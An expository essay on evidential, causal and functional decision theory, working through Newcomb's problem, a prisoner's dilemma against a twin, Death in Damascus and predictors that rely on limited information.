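# Functional and evidential decision theory on correlated agents and self-knowledge

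## What does evidential decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. Most theorists accept that a rational agent maximises expected utility, which means she takes the option whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by their probability. They disagree over which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses the probability of each result given that the agent takes the option. She therefore takes the act she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. Under causal decision theory (CDT), developed in the 1970s as a correction to Jeffrey's theory, she weighs only what an act would cause. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT),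 under which an agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results.

In most everyday choices the three rules give the same advice, because the act causes whatever correlates with it. They give different advice when a choice is evidence about something it does not cause. The usual example is the behavior of another agent who reasons in the same way, or who has already acted on a forecast of the choice.

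### Acts, states and conditional probability

Someone leaving home can take an umbrella or leave it behind. Those are her acts. The weather, rain or dry, is the state of the world, the part she is unsure about. Each act in each state produces an outcome, and a number, its utility, measures how much she values that outcome. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* has these utilities for the case:

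| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

She also has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. If her credence in rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.7 = −0.7, and leaving it has −10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = −3. So she should take it, even though she thinks the day will probably stay dry.

That calculation uses one credence in rain for both acts, which is harmless because carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather. Elsewhere the shortcut goes badly wrong. Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, has a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam:

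| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Whichever column is true, she is better off not having studied, so not studying *dominates* studying. This reasoning implies that nobody should ever study, and it is mistaken because studying makes passing more likely. She therefore needs a separate credence in passing for each act.

Evidential decision theory weights the utility of each outcome by the conditional probability P(s | a), read "the probability of s given a". This is the agent's credence in state s on the supposition that she takes act a. It equals P(s and a) divided by P(a), so P(a) must be greater than zero. If the student thinks she has a 0.9 chance of passing given that she studies and a 0.2 chance given that she does not, the expected utility of studying is 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1 and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she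 should study.

EDT is this procedure as a general rule. The value of an act is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

where u(a, s) is the utility of taking act a in state s and the sum runs over all the states. An evidential agent takes the act with the highest V.

Jeffrey called this quantity *desirability* and applied it to more than acts. In *Decision*, a later chapter revisiting the theory, he points out that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she can't influence the weather. Her preference reflects how well she expects things to go given sun and given rain. An act gets its score in the same way, as another proposition that might turn out true. V is often called "news value" because it measures how glad she would be to learn, before learning anything else, that she was going to take the act.

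One advantage of evidential decision theory is that an agent can apply it without settling what causation is, which philosophers still debate. The theory uses conditional probability instead, which has an exact definition. Another advantage is that the agent can divide up the states in any way that covers every case without overlap and get the same V, provided that each act together with each state determines everything she cares about.

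### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that challenged this theory. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a party through a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

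| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar stand for one unit of utility. Given that the agent one-boxes, her credence that the box is full is 0.99. Given that she two-boxes, it is 0.01. So

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

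and an evidential agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their discussion of EDT. That is a slip: their own FDT calculation, from the same probabilities and payoffs, has $990,000.) Nor does the result depend on near-perfect prediction. With these payoffs V favours one-boxing as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, a hair better than a coin.

### Conditioning and intervening

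CDT's formula differs from EDT's only in the probability it uses. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, the causal value of an act is U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s). Here do(a) denotes an *intervention*, in which the agent sets the act directly in her model of the world and recomputes only what causally depends on it. The three-node graph act ← disposition → box shows how this differs from conditioning. The agent's disposition causes her act and, through the predictor's forecast, determines the contents of the box, but her act has no effect on the box. Suppose that she gives herself a 0.5 chance of having a one-boxing disposition, that she will act on whichever disposition she has, and that the predictor reads dispositions with 99% accuracy. Her credence that the box is full therefore starts at 0.5. When she conditions on one-boxing, she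 infers from the act that she has the one-boxing disposition, so the box is full with probability 0.99. When she intervenes with do(one box), she deletes the arrow into the act, so her choice carries no information about her disposition. Since the act affects only her payoff, her credence in a full box stays at 0.5.

Statisticians would recognise this distinction. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the evidential quantity as the average utility among agents who actually take the act, and the causal quantity as the average utility if everyone were made to take it. In Newcomb's problem, most people who one-box are millionaires, but making everyone one-box after the predictor had left would not fill any empty boxes.

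Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing whatever the agent's credence p that the box is full. Neither intervention changes p, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more.

### Why the problem divided philosophers

Nozick presented the case as a conflict between maximising expected utility and never taking a dominated act, two principles that had both seemed safe. He reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem" (quoted in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*). Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the same article, with 39.0% favouring two boxes and 31.2% favouring one.

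Evidential and causal theorists each think the other camp is repeating the student's mistake. Evidential theorists say the two-boxer treats "full" and "empty" as though her choice had no bearing on which state she was in, just as the student did with "pass" and "fail". They can remove the dominance argument by dividing the states differently. If the states are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", one-boxing does better in the first and two-boxing does better in the second, while V is still $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Causal theorists reply that this redivision is the real error, because whether the predictor was right depends causally on what the agent does now, whereas the contents of the box do not. On their view, the student went wrong because studying *causes* passing. Both diagnoses explain the student's mistake, so the exam case gives no reason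 to prefer either.

Causal theorists have a good argument against one-boxing. Schwarz imagines that the agent has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants her to do as well as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million. The agent knows this before she hears the advice, and she would know what such a friend would say even if she had none. EDT still recommends one-boxing, against what she knows a fully informed and well-meaning adviser would say.

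The formal theory came from the same idea. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, later published as Stalnaker (1980), Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability in the formula with the probability of a "what if" statement of the form "if I were to take this act, that state would obtain". He granted that someone who has just two-boxed should bet against finding the million, and that she should have bet on finding it if she had one-boxed. But he thought this gave her no reason for regret, because by acting otherwise "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

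Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out the proposal in print in 1978, in the paper that gave two-boxing its classic defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they separated two kinds of expected utility. V measures how auspicious an act is, and U measures how effective it is in getting the agent what she wants. The two usually rise and fall together, but they diverge in Newcomb's problem, and Gibbard and Harper held that only U is a guide to action.

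In his 1981 paper *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis argued that the older, non-causal theory is simpler but sometimes gives the wrong answer. In his own version, the agent lists the hypotheses she entertains about how the things she cares about depend on her acts, and weights each by her unconditional credence. This method uses no special conditionals. In Newcomb's problem she has two hypotheses, "I find the million there whatever I do" and "I find it missing whatever I do", and two-boxing is better by $1,000 under each.

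Lewis objects that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, explains the phrase as favouring acts that bring good news about the world even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. On this view, the one-boxer gives up $1,000 for evidence that the million is there, even though the choice cannot affect whether it is.

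One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Causal theorists usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that the two-boxers never could have won a million. Schwarz compares two buttons, one marked "dark" and one marked "blonde", where people who press the button that matches their hair collect a million if they are blonde and a thousand if they are dark. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but a dark-haired person still has no reason to press it. The strength of this comparison depends on how closely hair colour resembles whatever the predictor based its prediction on. Deliberating at the buttons doesn't determine anyone's hair colour, whereas the predictor was forecasting the very deliberation that the agent is now going through.

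*Two-boxing is irrational* gives a subtler reply. Once the agent believes she will two-box, she expects to get a thousand dollars, and the only aim that could justify her choice is to get more than she *would* get if she took one box. The one-boxer can name an aim that isn't subjunctive, meaning that it doesn't refer to what would happen under another option. This reply will persuade only those who already distrust subjunctive aims, because a causal theorist holds that choosing consists in comparing what would happen under each option.

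Jeffrey came to doubt that Newcomb problems are decision problems. In *Decision* he argues that someone who is really deciding treats the probabilities of her own acts as free to change. As he reads it, the description of a Newcomb problem fixes both the probability of each state given each act and the probability of each act given each state. Together these determine how likely she is to take one box before she starts deliberating. For instance, if the prediction is 99% likely to be correct given either act, and also given either prediction, her probability of taking one box must be 50%. This objection is weaker against the version worked out above, which specifies only the probabilities of the states given the acts and leaves her free to be nearly certain of either act.

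An evidential agent considers every correlation between her act and an outcome, even when the act does not cause it, while a causal agent ignores all non-causal correlations. Gibbard and Harper inferred that nobody can consistently one-box in Newcomb's problem and also go on smoking in an imaginary world where a hidden lesion causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because the predictor made her forecast by modelling how the agent reasons and the lesion involves no such modelling. If they are right that this difference matters, an agent should consider some non-causal correlations and ignore others, and she needs a principle for telling them apart.

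## What does it mean to choose the output of a decision function?

Functional decision theorists hold that an agent should take into account the correlations that run through her own decision function and ignore other correlations that her act does not cause. A decision function is a mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act, much as addition takes two numbers and returns a third. When an agent deliberates, she is working out what her function returns for her beliefs, goals and observations. Something else may be computing the same result, or may have computed it already. If she imagines her own computation ending differently, she should imagine the other one ending differently too.

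### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows 7336 too. Neither calculator affects the other, and their circuits may be quite different. The displays match because the sum has one answer and both machines work. A cosmic ray could cause an error in one of them, but a small chance of error weakens the connection without removing it.

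When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behavior of each *subjunctively depends* on that function. Two things can also match without this dependence. Suppose calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently, on different sides of the universe, and their calculators would still agree. This suggests that matching sums don't require a common cause, such as the history of mathematics and engineering behind all calculators on Earth. It leaves open what does explain the agreement, and Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether mathematical functions exist as objects in their own right. They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example,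 a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

Subjunctive dependence also has no direction in time. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*), a forecast can depend on what an agent's function returns even if the predictor made the forecast before she was born. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent corresponds to the second calculator. It is harder to say how accurate or detailed the model must be for this dependence to hold.

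### The rule step by step

A functional agent needs three inputs. The first is a probability function P, which represents her credences. It covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones, so it might include a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all of her credence on 7336. The second is a graph G, whose arrows show what depends on what, both causally and through the outputs of functions. The third is her observation x. One variable in the graph, D, stands for "what FDT returns on P, G and x".

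To evaluate an act a, she sets D to a. She then follows the arrows leading out of D and recomputes everything they reach, directly or through other variables, and leaves the rest of her credences alone. The result is her hypothetical for a, and she works out the expected utility in it. She repeats this for every act available to her and takes the one with the highest score. In the notation used above for the other two theories, the score is

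F(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(D = a)) · u(a, s)

The functional formula has do(D = a) where the causal formula has do(a). A functional agent intervenes on the result of the reasoning that produces her act, whereas a causal agent intervenes on the physical act itself. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." FDT still recommends acts, as causal and evidential decision theory do, so the agent is not choosing which algorithm to have. She considers her algorithm only when she works out what each act is worth.

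Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the contrast in terms of types and tokens. The word "noon" contains two tokens of the letter type *o*. A causal agent imagines changing only one token, her own body's movement, whereas a functional agent imagines changing the type, the function's output on this input, which changes every token, including the one in the predictor's model.

In FDT, the observation x helps determine which variable the agent intervenes on, whereas a causal agent conditions her credences on what she sees. A functional agent who sees y instead of x intervenes on the variable for what FDT returns on P, G and y. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because she sees nothing relevant before choosing.

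The agent can make her decision using only a name for the output, without already knowing its value. The definition looks circular because the variable D mentions P and G, which themselves contain D. But someone can similarly write "let n be the value of 6288 + 1048" and work out what would follow if n were even, before doing the sum. A model can also contain an accurate description of itself, as the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Programmers use the same technique to write programs that print their own source code.

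A more serious gap is that the rule takes the graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that updates P to show what would be true if some logical sentence were true, but they did not know how to define one, so they use Pearl's *do* and require the agent to start with a graph that already contains the logical arrows. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody had done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares note that an agent who is unsure which of several graphs is right can calculate the score under each and average the results, weighted by her credence in each graph. She still needs a way to construct the candidate graphs.

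### Newcomb's problem in the functional graph

In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow ran from the disposition to the act, and another ran from the disposition to the prediction and from there to the opaque box. The functional graph keeps these arrows but replaces the disposition with D. The act and the contents of the box together fix the payoff.

If the agent sets D to "one box", she takes one box, and because the predictor is right 99% of the time, her credence that the box is full becomes 0.99. If she sets D to "both boxes", that credence becomes 0.01. An evidential agent uses the same two credences, so F has the same values as V. F(one box) is $990,000 and F(both boxes) is $11,000, so the functional agent takes one box. The table compares this with the other two theories, using a starting credence of 0.5 that the box is full.

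| | Operation on the model | Credence in a full box (one box / both) | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | Set the act | 0.5 / 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| FDT | Set the function's output | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The rows for EDT and FDT have the same numbers because no arrow in the graph leads into D and the agent's act always matches the value of D. Learning her act is therefore equivalent to learning D's value, and learning the value of a variable with no arrows into it changes her other credences exactly as setting it would. Levinstein and Soares argue that a physical condition such as a brain lesion can never have an arrow into D, because a fixed function returns the same output for the same input whatever state the agent's body is in.

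The numbers can differ when the case departs from this pattern. For example, something other than D might affect the act, the agent might not know which function she is running, or she might condition on an observation that depends on her function's output.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. Conditioning on the act therefore makes such a stranger more likely. Setting D to "take the $1" does not, because his presence does not depend on what her function returns, and in that hypothetical she ends up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100. Here the functional agent reasons as a causal agent would.

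The two operations also differ in that a functional agent can set D to an output she is certain it does not have, whereas an evidential agent cannot condition on an act to which she gives zero credence. Some functional decision theorists hope to replace the intervention with conditioning on the logical fact that D = a, which would make FDT a kind of evidential theory. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares had no formal definition of conditional probability that would work when the condition is logically false. The difference between FDT and EDT therefore depends partly on what mathematics is available.

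### An agent who is sure the box is full

A functional agent can foresee the result of her own calculation. She becomes almost certain that she will take one box, and so about 99% sure that the opaque box is full. It may seem that she should now change her mind and take both, because a causal agent with a credence of 0.99 in a full box would value both boxes at $991,000 and one box at $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent is confident that the box is full *because* she is confident that D, the output of her decision function, is "one box". To evaluate two-boxing, she sets D to "both boxes". This removes her reason for thinking that the box is full, so her credence that it is full in this hypothetical falls to 0.01. She can consistently believe that the box is full and that it would almost certainly be empty if her function returned something else. Similarly, they argue, a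 mathematician who is sure that Fermat's last theorem is true can still expect that elliptic curves would have different properties if it were false.

She thinks the prediction and her act agree for the same sort of reason that two calculators agree, so she doesn't have to believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. Her two scores, $990,000 and $11,000, also stay the same when she thinks about what she is likely to do, because an intervention on D overrides whatever credence she had in its value.

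The causal theorist will still object that one-boxing is a dominated act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this objection holds the function's output fixed while the body does something else. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. In their view, whether an act is dominated depends on how the agent constructs hypotheticals. If her hypotheticals keep the prediction tied to the function's output, switching from one box to both makes her worse off.

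Functional theorists are right that the dominance argument assumes causal hypotheticals and so cannot be an independent reason to accept them. But dominance in the functional sense assumes functional hypotheticals, so it cannot independently support those either. The comparison with the calculator is also limited, because an agent's movements can differ from what her decision function returns. If it returned "one box" and a muscle spasm made her grab both, she would leave with the million and the extra thousand. So the causal theorist is describing something that could physically happen, whereas the functional theorist is describing a function with an output it does not have. A functional theorist can accept this and still deny that the slip is relevant, because the agent is deciding what her reasoning should conclude, and she cannot reach a slip by reasoning.

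### When the three theories must agree

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, all three rules recommend the same act when the agent's act causes every correlation between itself and the other variables in the agent's model, apart from its correlation with D. Conditioning on the act, setting the act and setting D then give the same expected utility.

The student deciding whether to study meets this condition if studying causes the whole increase in the chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9. All three theories then value studying at 0.1 and not studying at −0.6.

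Now suppose part of the difference comes from a gene she cannot detect, which makes people more inclined to study and better at exams. If someone made everyone study, 70% would pass, and if someone stopped everyone from studying, 40% would. An evidential agent still uses 0.9 and 0.2, and she studies. A causal agent uses 0.7 and 0.4, which makes studying worth 1 × 0.7 + (−8) × 0.3 = −1.7 and not studying worth 5 × 0.4 + (−2) × 0.6 = 0.8, so she does not study. A functional agent does not study either, because whether she has the gene does not depend on what her function returns.

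The condition guarantees that the theories agree, but two of them can agree without it. EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the act is correlated with the box's contents but does not cause them. CDT and FDT agree whenever the outcome depends on the function's output only through the act.

### Imagining a different function instead

If an agent's function returns "one box" on some input, it does so by logical necessity. Its returning "both boxes" on that input is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337. FDT therefore requires the agent to reason from a *counterpossible*, a supposition that is logically impossible, and whether such reasoning makes sense is disputed.

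She might hope to avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a *different* function. That doesn't seem impossible, since people do make decisions in different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant like this, which they call FDT′. For each function on a list of candidates, the agent works out how well she would do if she ran it instead of her own. She then does whatever the best candidate would do. Her actual function, d, is the procedure that searches the list, and it is not itself on the list.

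In Newcomb's problem, the list might contain "always take one box" and "always take both", but the predictor's forecast was about d. If the agent imagines running "always take one box" while that forecast stays fixed, the contents of the box are the same in all her hypotheticals, and taking both looks better by $1,000. To get the answer she wanted, she must also imagine that everyone who predicts d forecasts one-boxing. That amounts to imagining that d returns an output it does not return, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid. The variant avoids this problem only where nothing else depends on what d returns, and in those cases choosing by CDT already leads to the same act as choosing by FDT.

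### Where the theory came from

Several people worked out parts of the theory before it had its present name. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), the philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among global policies. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) and a 2010 paper by Christopher Meacham as forerunners. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn and Yudkowsky with independently discovering that an agent should vary the logical output of her decision algorithm.

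Much of the rest took shape on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. That August, Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program S that receives an input X and must choose an output. If S returns Y rather than Z, every program that calls S on X gets Y. The choice also affects programs that call a logically equivalent program instead of S. Dai then treats the physical universe as another program with S running inside it. S does not explicitly revise its probabilities when it receives X, and the proposal later became known as *updateless decision theory*.

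Yudkowsky then gave his own account in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). It extends causal graphs with variables for the outputs of computations and represents the agent's decision as one of those outputs. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it. Soares and Fallenstein later wrote on the subject there because they wanted an exact account of what makes a decision good, so that people could build AI systems that decide reliably. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as the product of a long and largely unpublished exchange among several collaborators.

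The formula above omits one idea from this earlier work. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a *policy*, a plan that assigns an act to every observation she might make. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies. She works out what would happen if her function implemented each policy, picks the best one, and does what it prescribes for the observation she has made. The simpler rule in the formula varies only the output for that observation and leaves her credences about her outputs for other observations unchanged. In Newcomb's problem she observes nothing relevant, so a policy is just an act and the two versions coincide. Yudkowsky and Soares use the simpler rule for ease of exposition, since as far as they can tell the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

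## When does another agent's choice depend on mine?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts before the agent deliberates. The same disagreement arises when two people choose at the same time and reason in similar ways. The standard case is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection.

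### Playing against a twin

Yudkowsky and Soares set the game between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each knows that the other weighs the same considerations in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

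An agent who follows causal decision theory defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting gains her $1,000 either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so they each leave with $1,000.

An evidential agent needs two conditional probabilities. Let p be her credence that the twin cooperates given that she cooperates, and q her credence that the twin cooperates given that she defects. Then

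V(cooperate) = $1,000,000 × p

V(defect) = $1,001,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q) = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

She cooperates if p − q is greater than 0.001. If the twins' choices are equally likely to match whether she cooperates or defects, the threshold is a match rate of 50.05%, the same as for the predictor's accuracy.

An agent who follows functional decision theory asks what her reasoning should conclude, and her twin is going through the same reasoning. If it leads to cooperation, they both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it leads to defection, they both defect and she gets only $1,000, so she cooperates.

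Real people are never perfect copies of each other. Suppose the agent gives probability s to the hypothesis that her twin computes the same decision function as she does. Otherwise the twin acts independently of it and cooperates with probability r. When she sets her function's output to "cooperate", the twin cooperates with probability s + (1 − s)r. When she sets it to "defect", that falls to (1 − s)r. Therefore

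F(cooperate) = $1,000,000 × [s + (1 − s)r]

F(defect) = $1,000,000 × (1 − s)r + $1,000

The terms in r cancel when she compares the two, and she cooperates if s is greater than 0.001.

Both thresholds are tiny because the twin's cooperation is worth far more to the agent than defecting gains her. If the twin's cooperation is worth b to her and defecting gains her d whatever the twin does, each threshold is d/b. With b at $2,000 and d at $1,000, both rise to 0.5. A functional agent would then need to think her twin more likely than not to compute her function, and an evidential agent would need a match rate above 75%.

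### One match rate, two explanations

Now suppose the twins' choices match 60% of the time, whichever act the agent takes, and all of this agreement comes from their shared upbringing. Their parents gave them similar habits of generosity or suspicion, but the twins do not reason alike. As long as the agent does not already know which habits she has, her choice is evidence about her twin's. An evidential agent therefore values cooperating at 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000 and defecting at 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000, so she cooperates.

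An agent who follows functional decision theory defects. Her upbringing does not depend on what her decision function returns, so she thinks the twin is equally likely to cooperate whether she supposes that she cooperates or that she defects. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more.

A second pair also matches 60% of the time. There is a 20% chance that the twin computes the same function as the agent, and otherwise the twin's choice is effectively a coin toss, so the match rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The table gives each theory's values for cooperating and defecting, with a starting credence of 0.5 that the twin cooperates.

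| Source of the 60% match | EDT (cooperate / defect) | FDT (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing alone | $600,000 / $401,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| 20% chance of a shared function | $600,000 / $401,000 | $600,000 / $401,000 |

Someone who recorded only the choices of a thousand pairs of each kind could not tell the two kinds apart. A functional agent's decision depends on which kind of pair she belongs to, but an evidential agent has no reason to care.

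The two theories disagree in fewer cases than the table suggests, because an upbringing can also teach people to reason alike. If the functional agent assigns even a 0.2% probability to her parents having taught both children the reasoning she is now using, s is above the threshold and she cooperates. With these payoffs, the theories disagree only if she is almost certain that none of the reasoning is shared.

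### Where the probabilities come from

An evidential agent might get her 60% from a record of how other pairs behaved, but the record helps only if those pairs resemble hers in every respect she knows to be relevant. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) works out how much this matters, using predictors that need only ordinary technology. They sort people into categories, such as people who have taken a philosophy course, and predict from data on how often people in each category take one box.

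In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a first category, where 5% would one-box, and 20% are in a second, where 55% would. The predictor fills the opaque box for a random 13.9% of the first category and for everyone in the second, so the prediction is right for about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. With the usual Newcomb payoffs, an evidential agent who does not know her category expects $770,000 from taking one box and $231,000 from taking both.

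Suppose she learns that she is in the first category and knows the predictor's rule. Her box is full with probability 0.139 whatever she does, so taking one box has an expected value of $139,000 and taking both has an expected value of $140,000. If she learns that she is in the second category, she is certain that the box is full, and taking both again gains her $1,000. She would therefore take both boxes if she knew her category, whichever it was, but she takes one box while she doesn't know, because the 77% figure is evidence about her box only until she learns her category.

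Neal also imagines a philosophy graduate student who used to be a military intelligence officer. A predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students but have no skill at predicting former intelligence officers, so she may doubt that the 99% applies to her. A twin could likewise doubt that any figure for how often twins agree applies to their own case.

Some evidence suggests that people's choices are predictable in this way. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers. No such program existed, but 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time for each choice. The rule would probably be less accurate for new subjects,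 because the psychologists chose it to fit these 40 people.

A functional agent cannot infer s from a match rate, since both kinds of pair in the table have the same match rate. She has to look at how her twin decides, for instance whether the twin knows the same arguments and gives them the same weight, and then judge whether two processes that differ in detail are similar enough to count as one function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that nobody has a full theory of this similarity. So s still lacks a general definition, unlike the evidential agent's quantity, which is well defined but hard to estimate.

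### Death on Olympus

Functional theorists claim an advantage even when the two theories recommend the same act. In an example from Levinstein and Soares, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted where she will be and must go there. If she is somewhere else, she lives forever, which she values at 1,000. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, with no loss of utility either way, or she can climb Mount Olympus, which she values at -1,001. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at 1,501.

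| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so a causal agent never climbs. Because Death's forecasts are perfect, she dies in whichever city she chooses and gets 0. An evidential agent expects to meet Death wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets 500. A functional agent also climbs, because where Death goes depends on what her decision function returns. If Death is right only with probability a, and all of his accuracy comes from the agent's decision function, the evidential and functional agents still climb as long as a is greater than 1,001/1,501, or about two thirds.

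Levinstein and Soares say that EDT reaches this answer "for the wrong reason". They object that an evidential agent treats the link between her choice and Death's location as just another correlation, even though the link would still hold if she chose differently. Both agents climb and get the same payoff, so the objection must concern what they would do in other cases. In one such case, Death makes no forecasts. Instead, a seasonal wind draws him to one of the three places and inclines people, without their noticing, to go there too. If people meet Death just as reliably as before, an evidential agent still climbs. A functional agent stays in one of the cities, because the wind does not depend on her reasoning.

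The charge therefore has force only for someone who already thinks climbing is a mistake in the windy version. An evidentialist can answer that expecting to find Death wherever she goes gives her the same good reason in both versions. Levinstein and Soares need a separate case in which acting on a correlation is plainly foolish, and they offer one in which an evidential agent pays a blackmailer for good news about termites.

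### Predictors that know very little

Functional theorists also have to say which forecasts depend on an agent's function. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), objects that most ways of predicting someone don't involve running anything like her algorithm. The predictor might know only the agent's nationality, and rely on Scots tending to one-box and the English tending to two-box. It might have seen how she acted in the past, or have painted the transparent box in her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind. If functional decision theory treats all such forecasts as mere correlations, an agent who follows it will take both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was a main motive for the theory.

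Levinstein and Soares accept this result in at least one case. They suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that she knows the predictor looks only at eye colour. An agent who follows functional decision theory then takes both boxes, because her eyes would be blue whatever her function returned.

An evidential agent with the same knowledge also takes both boxes in this case. Like Neal's agent who has learned her category, she already knows what the predictor forecast and learns nothing more about it from her choice. The theories disagree when the predictor uses a trait that the agent cannot observe in herself, such as a gene. An evidential agent then takes one box if the trait predicts choices well enough, while a functional agent takes both.

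Elsewhere Levinstein and Soares count a forecast as dependent even though nobody modelled the agent. In their example, Death looks her up in an appointment book that lists where everyone will be. If she thinks the book is reliable, they argue, its entry depends on her decision procedure, and it lists Damascus because her procedure returns "stay". Reliability cannot be the whole explanation, since eye colour is also a 99% reliable predictor among blue-eyed people. They seem to mean that the book's entry would have been different if she had decided differently, whereas her eye colour would have been the same. That is plausible if the book was produced by something that tracked her reasoning. If someone compiled it from nationality and eye colour, its entry depends on her decision no more than those traits do. The agent therefore needs to know how the book came to be accurate, which the example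 does not specify.

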